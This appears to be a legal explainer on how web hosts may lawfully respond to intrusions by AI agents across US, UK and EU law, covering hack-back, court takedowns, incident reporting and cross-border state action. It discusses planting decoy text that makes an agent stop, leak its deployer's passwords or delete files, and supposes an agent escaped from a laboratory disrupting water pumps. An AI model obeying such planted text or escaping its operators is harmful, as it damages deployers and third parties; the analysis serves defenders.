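The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to all hosting services since February 2024, also limits how a host suspends users. A host that removes a user's content or suspends an account for breaking its terms must normally give the user a clear statement of reasons. Larger platforms must also provide a way to complain. The host doesn't have to warn the user in advance, but it must send the reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The explanation can be short, as long as it is truthful, and it needn't reveal where the host's canaries are.

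### Why a host may not strike back

A host might want to log in to the machine that an intruder's commands come from, see who is using it and delete what the intruder stole. In the United States this would normally break the CFAA, because the host has no permission to enter. The Computer Misuse Act forbids it in Britain, and so do the laws that EU countries passed under the 2013 directive. The US Act on information sharing protects defensive measures, but not those that damage somebody else's system or give the defender unauthorised access to it.

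Members of Congress have tried to change this. Tom Graves, a Republican from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given victims a defence against criminal charges if, after notifying the FBI, they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or watch what the attacker did. It would not have let them destroy other people's data, and it would not have protected them from civil lawsuits. Neither version reached a vote in the House. A 2021 Senate bill that would only have required a study of the idea also failed.

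Supporters argued that the police can investigate only a small share of attacks, while the victim is already watching the intruder and could act at once. They also hoped that attackers would hesitate if victims could follow them back to their own computers. The speed of AI agents strengthens the first argument but adds little to the second, because an operator who runs an agent on a stolen machine faces hardly any risk.

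Opponents replied that victims often misidentify their attackers, and feared that companies would interfere with police investigations, break foreign laws and provoke foreign governments. The July intrusion supports the worry about misidentification. A strike on the machine the agents worked from would have hit Modal's customer, who was also a victim. Graves's bill would have limited what a defender could do to such an intermediary, but the defender would first have had to recognise it as an intermediary.

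Striking back is also less useful against an agent than against a human intruder, because destroying a rented machine doesn't stop a model that runs elsewhere. If anything, this strengthens the case against private retaliation.

### Takedowns under a court's authority

Police can enter other people's machines if a court allows it. Since 2016, a US federal judge has been able to issue a single warrant for damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. In April 2021 the FBI used a court order to remove web shells from hundreds of mail servers across the country. It commanded each web shell to delete itself but left the owners to repair the flaw that had let the attackers in. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced a similar operation that had removed Chinese spying software from about 4,200 computers.

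Under the Investigatory Powers Act, British police can get warrants to interfere with equipment. EU countries rely on national law and often coordinate through Europol. In 2021, German police used the Emotet criminal network's update system to send an uninstaller to infected machines.

A company can also ask a court for help. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that was using stolen customer keys to misuse its AI services, and a federal court in Virginia let it seize a website central to the operation. Going to court is probably the best legal route for a large host whose intruder relies on a fixed web address, but a small host may find the lawyers too expensive.

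### Decoy text that disables an agent

A host who plants a sentence that makes an agent stop may be causing damage under the CFAA, even without entering anyone's computer. The Act forbids intentionally damaging another computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information or commands. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A prosecutor could argue that a stopped agent is a program that is no longer available.

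The host has a good defence to a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the text on its page only tells the agent to leave. The agent requested the page, the deployer can restart the agent, and the deployer's computer still works. The Supreme Court has also noted that the Act's definitions of damage and loss concern technological harm. The defence is weaker if the host falsely tells the agent that its task is complete, because the host is then trying to corrupt the agent's work.

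British law could be stricter. The Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a computer or program, even temporarily. The host would argue that it has the right to choose what its own website shows. The EU directive sets a higher threshold, since it concerns serious interference with a system and lets countries exclude minor cases. No court in any of the three jurisdictions seems to have ruled on decoy text aimed at an AI agent.

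The host's legal risk depends more on what the text makes the agent do than on the technique. If the text leads the agent to delete its deployer's files, the host has used the agent to cause damage on somebody else's computer. If it leads the agent to send back its deployer's passwords, the host may have gained access without permission. Even Miessler's harmless test command would run on a stranger's machine. A host that wants to avoid the dispute should ask the agent to open another page on the host's own site, or tell it to stop.

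### Who must report, and how soon

A host's reporting duties depend much more on its business and what the agent accessed than on who sent the agent. A host may have to report the intrusion before it knows whether the agent came from a criminal or from a laboratory's test.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Critical infrastructure companies that CISA's rule will define | 72 hours for a serious incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Passed in 2022, but binding only once CISA's final rule takes effect |
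| US: securities regulator's disclosure rule | Companies listed on US stock exchanges | 4 business days after finding that the incident is material | Since December 2023 |
| US: federal banking rule | Banks | 36 hours after finding that a serious incident has occurred | Since 2022 |
| US: state breach laws | Holders of residents' personal data | Varies, and 30 days for notifying people in California | In all 50 states |
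| EU: NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large firms in listed sectors, including cloud companies | Early warning in 24 hours, report in 72 hours, final report a month later | Through national laws, due in October 2024 |
| EU: GDPR | Whoever decides why and how to use the personal data | 72 hours, unless harm to people is unlikely | Since 2018 |
| EU: AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay after a serious incident | Since August 2025 |
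| UK: data protection law | The same parties as under the GDPR | 72 hours, with the same exception | In force |
| UK: Network and Information Systems Regulations | Essential services, cloud companies, online marketplaces and search engines | 72 hours | Since 2018 |

CISA proposed its rule for critical infrastructure in 2024 and later postponed the final version to 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to serious risks. That month the British government introduced a bill that would require a first notice within 24 hours. A host should check the status of each proposal before it writes its response plan.

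Most reporting deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident or decides that it is serious. Suppose a large European cloud company realises at 09:00 on Monday that an agent has caused a serious disruption and read customers' personal data. It must send its national authority an early warning by 09:00 on Tuesday and a fuller report by 09:00 on Thursday. It must also notify the affected customers without undue delay, since they have their own 72-hour reporting deadline under the GDPR.

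In the early warning, the company must say whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, but it can say that it doesn't know. Under EU rules for cloud companies, an intrusion that only looks malicious can be serious enough to report if it could cause severe disruption, so a host gains nothing by waiting to report until it knows whose agent was involved.

Deployers have fewer duties. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an intrusion like July's might not qualify. Both kinds of report go to public authorities, so neither replaces a direct warning to the host.

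### When the agent runs on machines abroad

If an agent's machines are in another country, the host's government would normally ask that country's government for help, because it can't simply send its own police to switch them off. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which covers the United States, Britain and nearly all EU countries, requires members to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day. One member can ask another to preserve data quickly while the formal request for it goes through.

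Suppose an agent on rented machines abroad is shutting down a British water company's pumps, and the government of the country hosting the machines doesn't answer. Britain could consider disabling the machines remotely, but states disagree about when this is lawful. France considers that another state can violate French sovereignty by penetrating French systems without permission. Britain has argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids such intrusions, although it accepts the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs.

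A state wronged by another may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make the responsible state stop. Countermeasures must be proportionate, and the injured state must normally ask the other to stop first. But the actions of an agent that escaped from a private laboratory don't count as acts of the state where the laboratory is based unless that state directed or controlled them. If it didn't, Britain would have to show that the state had itself broken a duty, such as the duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. The International Court of Justice recognised that duty in 1949, but governments disagree about how far it applies to computer networks.

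The plea of necessity fits an ownerless agent better, because it doesn't depend on who was responsible. A state may rely on it only if its action is the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. A threat to drinking water might qualify, but an intrusion into a model hub almost certainly wouldn't. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, which would require damage comparable to that of a military strike. A private host can't claim any of these rights, because they belong to states.

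### Measures open to a private host

Unless otherwise stated, the table applies to a host that has no court order. It also applies only to a host that complies with its contracts and data protection law. The table gives the general position for the EU, since national laws differ.

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log requests to its own systems | Lawful | Lawful, with notice to users | Lawful if necessary and proportionate |
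| Read all tenants' traffic indefinitely | Disputed | Unlawful in most cases | Unlawful in most cases |
| Order an agent or its deployer to leave | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Slow, block or suspend an account | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, usually with reasons |
| Isolate a machine that tenants share | Lawful if the contracts allow it | Lawful if the contracts allow it | Lawful if the contracts allow it |
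| Run canaries and honeypots on its own systems | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Plant text that makes an agent stop | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Plant a file that reports the address of any machine that opens it | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Plant text that makes an agent delete its deployer's files | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Enter the intruder's machine to look around or delete stolen data | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
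| Disable the deployer's machine | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Seize an intruder's web address under a court order | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful where national law provides for it |
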